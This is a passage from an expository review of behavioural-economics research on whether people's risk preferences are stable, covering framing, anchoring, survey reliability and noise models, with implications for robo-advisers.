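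Another 155 people chose between the same programs, described by the number of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the sure program. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of people (72 minus 22) would switch from the sure program to the gamble when the description changed.

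Kahneman and Tversky explain this by the reference point from which people measure outcomes. People treat lives saved as gains, and they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain. They treat deaths as losses, and they tend to take risks to avoid a loss. People give conflicting answers even when they answer both versions within a few minutes. When they notice the conflict, they are typically puzzled and want to be consistent, but they still want to give both answers. The answers shift in a predictable direction, so people are not answering at random, as they would if they had no attitude at all.

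Framing can also lead people to choose something that is worse whatever happens. Kahneman and Tversky gave 150 people two decisions together. They could have a sure $240 or a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and they also had to accept either a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most (73 percent) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while only 3 percent did the opposite. Adding up the outcomes gives:

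- The popular combination: a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760
- The unpopular combination: a 25 percent chance to win $250 and a 75 percent chance to lose $750

When Kahneman and Tversky showed 86 people these totals, all of them picked the better one. If a financial questionnaire covers gains and losses separately, following both answers could leave a client with the worse total.

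### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might really have to buy something. The table gives their average answers for four of the products.

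| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers. But all three groups offered about twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and more than 95 percent of the students put the keyboard first. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

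Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, choose arbitrarily within it for their first answer, and then keep later answers consistent with that one. A student who has just agreed to pay $25 for the average wine can hardly offer less for the better one. The answers therefore look like stable preferences to a researcher who checks only whether people offer more for better products.

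Lack of information about the products might explain some of this, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an experience that people could sample before pricing it. They played 132 participants an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. All then named the payment they would require to listen to noises of different lengths. The average was about 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and experience with the noise didn't reduce the difference.

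Later research makes the anchoring effect look less dramatic. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries, according to their abstract, which Jason Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka observe that anchors reliably shift people's estimates in the classic tasks, but studies of what people will pay have had inconsistent results. Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the data. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that one well-known "failure to replicate" was entirely consistent with the original results.

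The economist Zacharias Maniadis, summarizing a meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. Paying participants made no discernible difference. The effect was larger when the number was not random, perhaps because people reasonably took it as a hint about what the product was worth. An arbitrary number probably changes the prices people give somewhat, but the threefold differences among the business students are a poor guide to how much.

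### Comparisons and reminders

People choosing between two bets see both, but people pricing bets usually see one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) discusses experiments that isolate this difference by keeping the response scale the same. In one, participants said what salary they would pay a programmer who knew a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

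Participants who saw both candidates offered more to the one with experience, $33,200 compared with $31,200 for the one with good grades. Participants who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with good grades, $32,700 compared with $26,800 for the one with experience. Hsee and colleagues explain that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Most students know that 4.9 out of 5 is excellent, but they have little idea whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10.

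This is weaker evidence against stable preferences than the other reversals. The comparison gives people information, so someone who had always wanted an experienced programmer could give both sets of answers. The reversal also suggests a weakness in the 0-to-10 scale for willingness to take risks. The scale offers nothing to compare, so a client who doesn't know how much risk other people take may not know what a 6 means.

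Reminding people of their earlier answers can influence them too. In one experiment, 240 members of a British online survey panel made risky decisions and then received feedback on what they had chosen, which for some of them was false. The preferences of those who received false feedback moved in its direction, and this influenced their later decisions. People may therefore work out what they want partly from what they believe they chose before. But someone who has forgotten her exact answer also has good reason to trust the record, so the result doesn't prove that she had no preference to begin with. Even so, a robo-adviser should be careful about showing clients last year's risk score and asking them to confirm it.

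### Markets, practice and simpler questions

These experiments provide good evidence that format affects people's answers, because the researchers changed the format and kept the options the same. They can't show how much format affects ordinary answers, because the researchers picked questions where it was likely to matter. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the bets in each pair nearly the same expected value, and the two disease programs save the same number of people on average. A small influence can change a choice between nearly equal options. Format probably matters less when one option suits a person much better, although the popularity of the inferior pair of gambles shows that it can still matter.

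People in experiments also tend to be new to the task, and some of the effects shrink as they gain experience. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), which covered markets, incentives and the type of response, with reducing the incidence of reversals. When people sold bets in repeated auctions, their opening prices produced the usual reversals, but their closing prices produced reversals worth significantly less money.

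Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would explain this as people finding out what they wanted all along. But traders who are unsure of their own price may instead move towards everyone else's, which would shrink reversals even if nobody had discovered what a bet was worth to them.

Practice without a market has had less clear effects. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave 97 economics students two tasks each. One was a list of 10 or 20 choices between lotteries, like Holt and Laury's. In the other, simpler task, students picked one of five or six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. For each task, the students answered once, practised for 24 unpaid rounds with a 20-sided die, and answered again. As a group, their caution did not change significantly on either list or on the six-gamble task. On the five-gamble task they moved slightly towards riskier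 gambles, but the change was only of borderline statistical significance.

Caferra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the lists, especially the longer one, produced stronger changes in behaviour. They also report that students who made errors while practising on the lists were more likely to become risk-averse, which suggests that complicated tasks partly measure confusion. Individual students could have changed in opposite directions without changing the average. But students' first and last answers were more closely correlated on the lists than on the simple tasks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that answers on the lists were less stable. Everyone practised, so the experiment can't separate the effects of learning from the noise in any repeated answer.

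Simplifying the question made a much bigger difference in an experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna. Their long shot offered a 25 percent chance of £50, and their safer bet an 80 percent chance of £12. The 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sure sums, which let the researchers estimate the sure sum each person valued as much as the bet. At other points in the session, participants stated these values directly with a slider, in a task that didn't mention buying or selling.

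Only 13 people showed a reversal when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices, compared with 118 when they used the stated values. The long shot's average value was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times, although it could never pay more than £12 and they typically valued the long shot at more than that. Imprecise preferences could explain this only if people were unsure of the long shot's value over a very wide range.

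Each method gave orderly results on its own. People who stated a high value for one long shot tended to state a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between stated and inferred values for the same long shot was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals people's true preferences. A program that collected stated values from these people would record 85 percent of them as rating the long shot more highly, while one that collected their choices would record them taking the safer bet 80 percent of the time.

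## Surveys that repeat the question and compare measures

Household surveys are a less selective test than the experiments on preference reversals. Researchers ask thousands of people ordinary questions about risk, then ask the same people again months or years later. Some surveys also measure attitudes to risk in several ways, so researchers can check whether the people who look cautious on one measure also look cautious on another.

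### How stable the answers are

Bagaïni and colleagues combined 33 such surveys, with 579,114 respondents. They counted each country in an international survey as a separate sample, which gave 57 samples. They kept only measures that a survey had repeated in a consistent format, and correlated the same people's answers across every pair of dates up to 20 years apart. They did this separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group, and got 74,264 test-retest correlations.

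The surveys contained behavioural tasks, self-ratings of willingness to take risks, and many frequency measures, which are questions about how often people do risky things. One example is how many times the respondent drank alcohol in the past week. Frequency measures and self-ratings both rely on people's own reports, but frequency measures cover what people do rather than how they see themselves.

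A test-retest correlation of 0.45 over five years could reflect noise or real change. Correlations over many different gaps help to separate the two, because noise lowers them all equally, while real change lowers them more as the gap grows. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fitted this curve:

r(t) = rel × (change × (stab^t − 1) + 1)

Here r(t) is the correlation between answers given t years apart, and rel is the reliability. The term change is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from things that can change, such as their health or job. The term stab, the stability of change, is how well those things last from one year to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

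Suppose that rel is 0.61, change is 0.4 and stab is 0.8. With no gap, the correlation equals the reliability, 0.61. It falls to 0.56 after one year, 0.45 after five and 0.39 after ten, then levels off at about 0.37 because 60 percent of the reliable differences between people are permanent in this example (0.6 × 0.61 ≈ 0.37).

The table gives the reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated. The intervals are the ranges to which their model assigns a 95 percent probability.

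| Kind of measure | Average reliability | 95% interval | Least reliable area | Most reliable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | Work, 0.52 | Recreation, 0.66 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | Ethics, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

By these estimates, random error accounts for about 40 percent of the differences between people's self-ratings and 75 percent of the differences between their results on a task. The tasks are less reliable even though most combine several choices, which normally reduces random error.

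Frequency measures vary greatly around their average reliability. Smokers know roughly how much they smoke, and addiction keeps the amount steady, so a reliability of 0.91 for smoking is poor evidence of a stable taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues make a similar point about opportunity, noting that people who own a car have more chances to drive dangerously.

For self-ratings and frequency measures, the correlations fell substantially as the gap between measurements grew. They fell less for tasks, because little of the variation in task results was reliable to begin with. An earlier, smaller review by Mata and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 for self-ratings after five years, with hardly any decline over the next five. For choices between lotteries, the correlation was about 0.2 after five years, but that estimate was very uncertain, and no data were available for longer gaps.

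People's self-ratings and their reported drinking, smoking and drug use were more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. Stability on the tasks did not vary noticeably with age. Men and women were about equally stable on all three kinds of measure.

Bagaïni and colleagues also asked why some of the 74,264 correlations were higher than others. The features they recorded explained half of the variation. Which survey the data came from accounted for 19 percent, more than the area of life (14 percent), the gap between interviews (7 percent) or age (5 percent). The kind of measure accounted for only 4 percent, partly because fewer than 1,700 of the correlations came from tasks. The large effect of the survey suggests that a company can't assume that a published reliability holds for its own questionnaire.

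Self-rated willingness to take risks is fairly stable compared with other psychological characteristics. Mata and colleagues estimated that the Big Five personality traits had a ten-year correlation of about 0.6, only slightly higher than the correlation for self-rated risk-taking. For life satisfaction and mood, it was between 0.35 and 0.4. Bagaïni and colleagues also found self-ratings of risk-taking a little less stable than personality traits, but the tasks were less reliable than any other measure they compared, including measures of mood.

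*Measuring time and risk preferences*, however, reports high reliability for two choice tasks and describes the individual characteristics they measure as "remarkably stable over time". A well-designed task may therefore be reliable, even though the average task in a household survey is not. Results on the two tasks correlated well with people's financial decisions but hardly at all with most of their decisions in other areas.

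The self-ratings can't be mostly non-attitudes, since random answers would produce correlations near zero. But repeating a question can't rule out that people construct their preferences when asked, so comparing different measures is a better test of whether they have one underlying preference.

### How well different measures agree

For each sample with at least two measures of risk preference, Bagaïni and colleagues correlated every pair of measures that the same people answered in the same round. The average correlation was 0.17, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.19.

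Household surveys usually have room for only a few such measures. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compares 39 of them in 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin. They completed 22 self-rating scales, eight frequency scales and eight behavioural tasks, one of which yielded two measures. Seven of the tasks paid real money. The table shows the average correlations from this study beside those from the household surveys.

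| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues | Frey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-rating and task | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Self-rating and frequency measure | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Frequency measure and task | 0.02 | 0.03 |

None of these averages reaches 0.5, the usual minimum for two measures of the same thing. In both datasets, self-ratings agree most with each other, and tasks agree hardly at all with the frequency of risky acts. The datasets differ on whether self-ratings are closer to what people do in tasks or to what they report doing in life, so neither result supports a firm conclusion.

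Some of the disagreement is due to noise, because two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if they capture the same thing. But when Frey and colleagues corrected for measurement error, a clear gap remained between the tasks and the other measures. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation between correlations, while whether the two measures covered the same area of life explained 11 percent and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5 percent.

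Averages can also hide a strong relationship between a few measures, or one that doesn't follow a straight line. To allow for this, Frey and colleagues ranked all 1,507 participants on each measure, from most to least willing to take risks, and then averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agreed perfectly, the most daring person would have an average rank near 1. If the measures had nothing in common, high and low ranks would cancel out and almost everyone's average would be near the middle. For the tasks, the averages were bunched almost as closely as if the ranks were random. For the self-ratings, the spread was between what random ranks and perfect agreement would produce.

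### A general factor of risk preference

Low correlations between single measures don't rule out a common preference that each of them captures weakly. Researchers on intelligence faced the same problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor summarises much of that pattern. Frey and colleagues looked for a similar factor in their 39 measures, using a model in which a person's score on each measure has three parts:

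score = a × R + b × F + remainder

R is a general factor that can influence every measure. F is a specific factor that influences only a few of them, such as those about health or driving. The remainder is unique to each measure and includes random error. The weights a and b differ between measures, and if a is zero for a measure, the general factor has no influence on that measure.

The general factor, R, and seven specific factors together explained 31 percent of the differences in people's scores. R accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. Similar models explain 50 percent in research on intelligence and up to 62 percent in research on mental illness. R had substantial weight in several of the self-ratings and frequency measures, such as those about smoking, but little or none in the tasks.

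When Frey and colleagues set a stricter criterion for including a measure, 13 of the 39 remained, none of them tasks, and the explained share rose to 53 percent. The general factor looks tidier partly because the researchers had dropped the measures that didn't fit.

The best evidence that R is a lasting characteristic comes from 109 participants who repeated the whole set of measures after six months. Their R scores had a test-retest correlation of 0.85, compared with an average of 0.68 for single self-ratings, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. Adding up many measures reduces noise, which would account for some of the difference. But Frey and colleagues point out that combining measures doesn't guarantee stability, since the specific factor they extracted from several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves.

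The tasks' figure of 0.46 is well above the reliability of 0.25 in the household surveys. The laboratory tasks were probably longer and better supervised than an interviewer could manage in a home visit. But six months is short compared with the life of a pension, and 109 people is a small sample.

### Changing category with the task

An adviser usually needs a label for a client, such as "cautious" or "adventurous", rather than the client's rank among other people. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) examined how consistent such labels were across six of the tasks that the same 1,507 people had completed. They counted people as risk-seeking if they took more risk than would maximise the average payoff, and as risk-averse if they took less.

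Two of the tasks resemble games. In one, participants pump up a balloon on a screen and earn a little with each pump, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. In the other, they turn over cards that add to their winnings until they stop or hit a card that ends the round with a loss. In the remaining tasks, participants choose between gambles, and one of these tasks is a version of Holt and Laury's list.

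The share of participants labeled risk-seeking was zero in the balloon game, 24 percent on Holt and Laury's list, and 79 percent in the card game. Only 13 percent had the same label on all six tasks, hardly more than the 9 percent Pedroni and colleagues got by chance when they shuffled participants' results within each task.

The balloon game is a slightly unfair comparison, because participants don't know when a balloon is likely to burst and have to learn it as they play. They could be cautious because they expect it to burst early. However, the results were much the same after Pedroni and colleagues used a model to separate learning from willingness to take risks. Differences in numeracy didn't explain the inconsistency either, and it remained after correcting for measurement error.

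People's ranks were somewhat more consistent than their labels. The correlations between tasks were all positive, but they ranged only from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between Holt and Laury's list and another set of price lists, so similar tasks do correlate more strongly. But 0.34 is still weak for two tasks in which people choose between lotteries with stated odds.

Pedroni and colleagues tested whether each person applies the same underlying rules to all the tasks. They used Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes a person by how they value money, how they weigh probabilities, and how much more a loss matters to them than an equal gain. They estimated these quantities separately for three tasks, and the estimates from different tasks barely correlated. The typical participant gave losses more weight than gains in the two lottery tasks but less weight in the card game.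 The same model fit best on all three tasks for only 17 percent of participants.

Pedroni and colleagues take this as support for the view that people construct risk preferences when someone elicits them. They also think it is too early to conclude that no consistent preference exists, because every rank correlation was positive and self-ratings agree better. They deliberately chose a varied set of tasks, and a narrower set would probably have produced more agreement. But a company that replaced its questionnaire with a game would also be choosing from this varied set, and its choice could largely determine how many of its clients looked adventurous.

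### Why self-ratings agree more than tasks do

Self-ratings could also correlate with each other and stay steady for years without any common preference behind them, because they share a format and reflect the same self-image. A woman who thinks of herself as careful may give a low number to one question after another, whatever she does in practice. Another respondent may always tick near the middle of the scale.

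The German Socio-Economic Panel has six questions about willingness to take risks, which use the same wording and scale but refer to risk in general, driving, money, sport, career and health. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of around 0.5 between them. The more varied scales that Frey and colleagues used had an average correlation of only 0.20. The shared format may account for part of the difference, but so may content, since the varied scales also covered traits such as impulsiveness and how easily people get bored.

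A shared format can't fully explain why the self-ratings agreed. Frey and colleagues presented the self-ratings together, which might have encouraged people to answer them alike, but they also presented the tasks together, and the task results hardly agreed. The general factor also extended to reports of smoking, drinking and other concrete behaviour. These are still self-reports, but a habit of ticking low numbers wouldn't by itself make someone report that they don't smoke.

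Friends and relatives provide a more independent check. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. This counts against the idea that self-ratings are pure self-deception, though friends and relatives may partly repeat what the person has told them.

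Frey and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memory. When people rate their willingness to take risks, they recall occasions when they took or avoided risks, and typical examples come to mind easily each time. A rating therefore sums up decisions made over many years, while a task records a handful made in one session. Most of Arslan and colleagues' respondents said that they had drawn on their own experience or behaviour, which roughly matches this process.

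The memory explanation is compatible with constructed preferences, because people may work out a number each time from much the same memories. Answers produced this way might be good enough for an automated adviser, at least until the client forms a vivid new memory.

A rating built from memories also reflects how a person has lived, which depends on money and opportunity as well as taste. Someone who has never had savings may remember taking few financial risks. The evidence is mixed. Dohmen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between household income and general willingness to take risks, whereas Frey and colleagues found no systematic link between R and socio-economic status in their younger sample.

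Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task may override people's ordinary tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect the results. A task's stakes may also be too small to engage people, although self-ratings have no stakes and still agree better than tasks do. Each task also draws attention to different things, such as the size of a prize or the last balloon that burst, so each may lead people to construct a different preference.

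Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, offer an explanation more favourable to standard economics. Most tasks measure only risk aversion, the dislike of an uncertain payoff compared with a sure one. They argue that survey questions often relate to real behaviour because the questions also capture prudence and temperance. A prudent person saves more when the future becomes less certain, and a temperate person who already faces one risk is reluctant to take on another. If Schneider and Sutter are right, a self-rating and a lottery task could disagree while both measure stable preferences correctly, because they measure different ones.

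### What the answers predict

Whatever self-ratings measure, they are related to how people live. Dohmen and colleagues compared the German panel's six questions with four behaviours that respondents reported: holding stocks, playing sports, being self-employed and smoking. They controlled for sex, age, height, parents' education, income, wealth and debt. The best predictor of each behaviour was usually the question about the same area of life.

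The table shows how much more common each behaviour was among people who scored one standard deviation higher (2.2 to 2.7 points) on the matching question.

| Question about willingness to take risks in | Behaviour | Relative increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Being self-employed | 43% |
| Financial matters | Household holds stocks | 34% |
| Sports and leisure | Active in sports | 22% |
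| Health | Smoking | 20% |

These differences between groups are sizeable, but they are much less informative about individuals. For example, if 30 percent of households with an average answer held stocks, about 40 percent of those with an answer one standard deviation higher would hold them. A program that assumed every household with the higher answer held stocks would be wrong about 60 percent of the time.

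Respondents to the survey also imagined having 100,000 euros and said how much they would invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. Their answers predicted whether they held stocks, but not whether they smoked or were self-employed. This fits the pattern in *Measuring time and risk preferences*, where the choice tasks were related mainly to financial decisions. It also favours using such questions in financial programs, where predicting whether a client smokes is unnecessary.

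Respondents reported their behaviour and their willingness to take risks in the same survey, so a shared self-image could strengthen the link between the two. This is less of a concern in Dohmen and colleagues' paid lottery experiment, where survey answers predicted real choices. About 78 percent of participants in the experiment were risk-averse, 13 percent were roughly neutral and 9 percent were risk-seeking, close to what Holt and Laury found at comparable stakes.

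It is also unclear whether the attitude or the behaviour came first. *On the stability of preferences*, a study of people who start businesses, found that people become more willing to take risks, relative to others, after they become self-employed. The rise was large and remained after the researchers controlled for individual characteristics and time spent in self-employment. So part of the 43 percent difference in the table may exist because running a business changes how people see risk, and not because people who dislike risk avoid self-employment, as Dohmen and colleagues expected.

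### Change with age, events and shocks

People's circumstances change between interviews, and their preferences may change with them. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) reviews the evidence in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* and concludes that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not nearly stable enough to support the standard economic assumption that they never change. *Stability of risk preferences in the presence of misclassification* (2012) reaches much the same conclusion using the German panel, after adjusting for people who tick the wrong category.

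Schildberg-Hörisch proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution instead of a single number. The mean moves slowly, and the person's preference on a given day varies around it for reasons that researchers can partly identify. She distinguishes gradual change over a lifetime, the possibly lasting effects of shocks such as economic crises and natural disasters, and the temporary effects of emotions, stress or depleted self-control. An automated adviser should probably ignore a client's bad mood, but it should certainly take account of a lasting change.

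Willingness to take risks generally falls with age. In the German data from 2004, it fell steadily among men. Among women it dropped quickly from the late teens to age 30, then stayed level until the mid-fifties, when it began to fall again. Dohmen and colleagues saw the same pattern among women who never had children, so motherhood alone doesn't explain it. These data compare people of different ages in a single year, so the decline could reflect differences between generations. But Mata and colleagues also report a decline, on average, in studies that follow the same people over time.

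Everyone can grow more cautious without changing rank. Mata and colleagues compare this to intelligence. People who score above their classmates when young tend to do so decades later, although everyone does worse after a sleepless night and most people reason more slowly in old age.

Evidence on particular life events is more limited. *Personal life events and individual risk preferences*, a study published by the pension research network Netspar, examined changes in marital status, parenthood and employment, using both self-ratings and tasks with real money. It warns the financial industry not to underestimate the effects of such events and suggests measuring preferences again after them, but says more research is needed for robust results. The research doesn't yet provide an estimate that a program could use to adjust a client's risk score after, for example, the birth of a child.

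Economic shocks are harder to interpret because they change several things at once. After a stock market crash, investors have less money, but they may also expect lower returns and more crashes. These expectations could lead them to sell their shares even if their attitude to risk hadn't changed. In an experiment reported in *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann took away some of the participants' wealth while keeping their expectations of risk and return fixed. The loss had no significant effect on risk preferences overall, and in particular it didn't make people more risk-averse.

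The experiment suggests that some of the apparent change after real crashes may be a change in beliefs. But it is weak evidence about severe shocks, because losing part of an experimental payment is very different from losing a job or a house. The general survey question doesn't specify odds or stakes, so people's answers could depend on how dangerous they think the world is, as Dohmen and colleagues acknowledge. A client who moves from 6 to 4 after a crash may want less risk, or may believe that the same portfolio has become riskier. In the second case, a program that lowers both its own forecasts and her risk score would be adjusting twice for the same news.

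### From the population to one person

Most of the evidence that risk preferences are stable concerns how people rank within a group. It gives researchers good reason to compare groups, to estimate how many people will buy shares, or to conclude that a self-rating contains real information. Converting the correlations into probabilities helps show how much the evidence reveals about one person.

The table shows where people who score in the most risk-willing third of a population on one measurement would fall on a second, assuming that scores follow a bell curve both times.

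| Comparison | Correlation | Still in the top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor from 39 measures, after six months | 0.85 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Self-rating, after five years | 0.5 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Choices between lotteries, after five years | 0.2 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Self-rating, then a task in the same survey | 0.15 | 39% | 33% | 27% |
| No relationship | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

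If a robo-adviser sorted its clients into three equal groups by self-rating, about 45 percent of the adventurous group would belong in a different group five years later, and one in seven would belong in the cautious group. The correlation of 0.5 is respectable by the standards of psychology. It supports using the answer as a starting point and asking again, but not managing someone's pension for decades based on a single answer.

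The fourth row is harder to reconcile with a single risk preference. A client in the top third by self-rating has a 27 percent chance of being in the bottom third on a task given in the same round of the survey, so a change in her life is unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating the self-rating every year would not resolve this discrepancy.

The correlation of 0.85 in the first row required a daylong session, which no company could ask of its customers. Like all the other figures, it measures only rank order.

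The table is also based on the assumption that everyone is equally changeable, which may be wrong. If half of the clients always gave the same answer and the other half answered at random, the correlation would still be 0.5, but an old answer would be safe to act on for the first half and worthless for the second.

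## Statistical models that separate noise from preference

People may have stable preferences even though measures of risk attitude correlate weakly with one another. They may know roughly what they want but report it badly because they misread a row, round to the nearest box or stop concentrating. On this view, the preference stays fixed and the variation between answers is noise. This is probably the best defence of stable preferences, because researchers can test its predictions.

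### How a fixed preference produces changing answers

The usual version of this idea is the random utility model, which keeps the economist's utility function but adds chance to the choice. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses a common form of it for choices between lotteries:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B)) / T))

P(A) is the probability that a person chooses A over B, U(A) and U(B) are the fixed utilities of the two options, e is about 2.718, and T is the amount of noise. If the options are equally good, the person picks A half the time. As A's advantage grows, P(A) rises towards 1, and it rises faster when T is small. People therefore rarely pick the worse option when the utilities are far apart, but often do when they are close.

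Under this model, a person with a fixed preference can complete Holt and Laury's list of ten choices differently on two occasions. If a woman's r is always 0.5, the safe option in row 6 scores 1.35 and the risky one 1.30. With T at 0.05, she chooses the safe option 98 percent of the time in row 5, 73 percent in row 6 and 12 percent in row 7. If her errors in different rows are independent, two completed lists will contain the same number of safe choices about 51 percent of the time and differ by one about 44 percent of the time.

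Holt and Laury's participants varied about as much as the model predicts when they repeated the list. This doesn't prove the model, since it would fit less well with another value of T. But answers can vary this much without any change in the underlying preference.

The model's choice probabilities depend only on the utility difference divided by the noise level, T, so someone who picks A 73 percent of the time may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak one and choose carefully. To separate preference from noise, researchers assume that one utility function and one noise level apply to all of a person's choices. The estimates are reliable only if that assumption holds.

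A simpler model is the "trembling hand", in which people follow their preference except for a constant chance of picking at random. This model predicts that people make mistakes as often in easy choices as in hard ones. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) uses it.

### How much one answer is worth

The same idea can be used to estimate the error in ratings on a scale. At a reliability of 0.61, one answer on the German scale has a standard error of 2.4 × √(1 − 0.61), or about 1.5 points.

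If everyone's errors follow the same bell curve, 95 percent of answers fall within about three points of the person's long-run average. The investor who ticked 6 could easily have a long-run average of 4 or 8.

A program can estimate her preference slightly more accurately by also using other clients' answers. If their average answer is 5, the best estimate for her is 5 + 0.61 × (6 − 5) = 5.6, because an above-average answer is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one. The error in this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

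Asking again helps more. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k answers, each with reliability rel:

k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel)

For two answers, this is 1.22 / 1.61, or about 0.76.

| Answers averaged | Reliability | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

The behavioural tasks in the household surveys had a reliability of 0.25, so a person would have to do a task five times before their average score was as reliable as a single self-rating.

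The formula requires a stable preference and independent errors. Asking four times in one sitting would probably make the errors dependent, because people remember what they ticked. A client who thinks of her motorcycle whenever she reads the word "risk" will also make the same error every time, and averaging her answers won't remove it.

### Whether noise explains the disagreement

The attenuation formula shows how far noise lowers the correlation between two measures:

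observed correlation = true correlation × √(rel₁ × rel₂)

If a self-rating has a reliability of 0.61 and a task has a reliability of 0.25, the square root of their product is about 0.39. That is the highest correlation to expect between them, even if both measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true one of about 0.1 / 0.39 = 0.26, and the household surveys' average of 0.15 implies 0.38. Noise accounts for part of the disagreement, but if it were the only cause, the corrected correlation would be close to 1.

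This calculation uses reliabilities estimated from other data. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a method that doesn't need outside estimates. Participants answer two similar versions of each measure. If the random errors in the two versions are independent, any correlation between the answers must come from something other than random error. The method therefore uses each version to correct for random error in the other, and combines all the pairings to estimate what the correlation between two measures would be without noise.

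Gillen and colleagues applied the method to students at Caltech. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) report in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* that the correlations between four measures of risk attitude ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it. Gillen and colleagues warn that ignoring measurement error can lead researchers to mistake badly measured known phenomena for new ones.

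Bokern and colleagues then applied the same correction to 4,282 working adults in the Netherlands, who completed four self-ratings and four tasks with a chance of real payment.

| Pair of measures | Correlations before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Task and self-rating | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

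Once noise is removed, some pairs of tasks seem to measure nearly the same thing, as do some pairs of self-ratings. This supports the view that preferences are stable, even though the raw correlations between tasks look very weak. But no task came close to agreeing with a self-rating.

Self-ratings also predicted behaviour better than tasks did. Bokern and colleagues linked the answers to official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and to participants' reports of hand-washing and social distancing during the pandemic. Every self-rating was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, while no task was related to more than three. Correcting for noise strengthened the relationships but produced few new ones.

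People may have at least two stable characteristics, one that self-ratings measure and another that tasks measure. If so, preferences would still be stable, but a designer would have to decide which of the two a pension program should use.

### Tasks that distort a perfect preference

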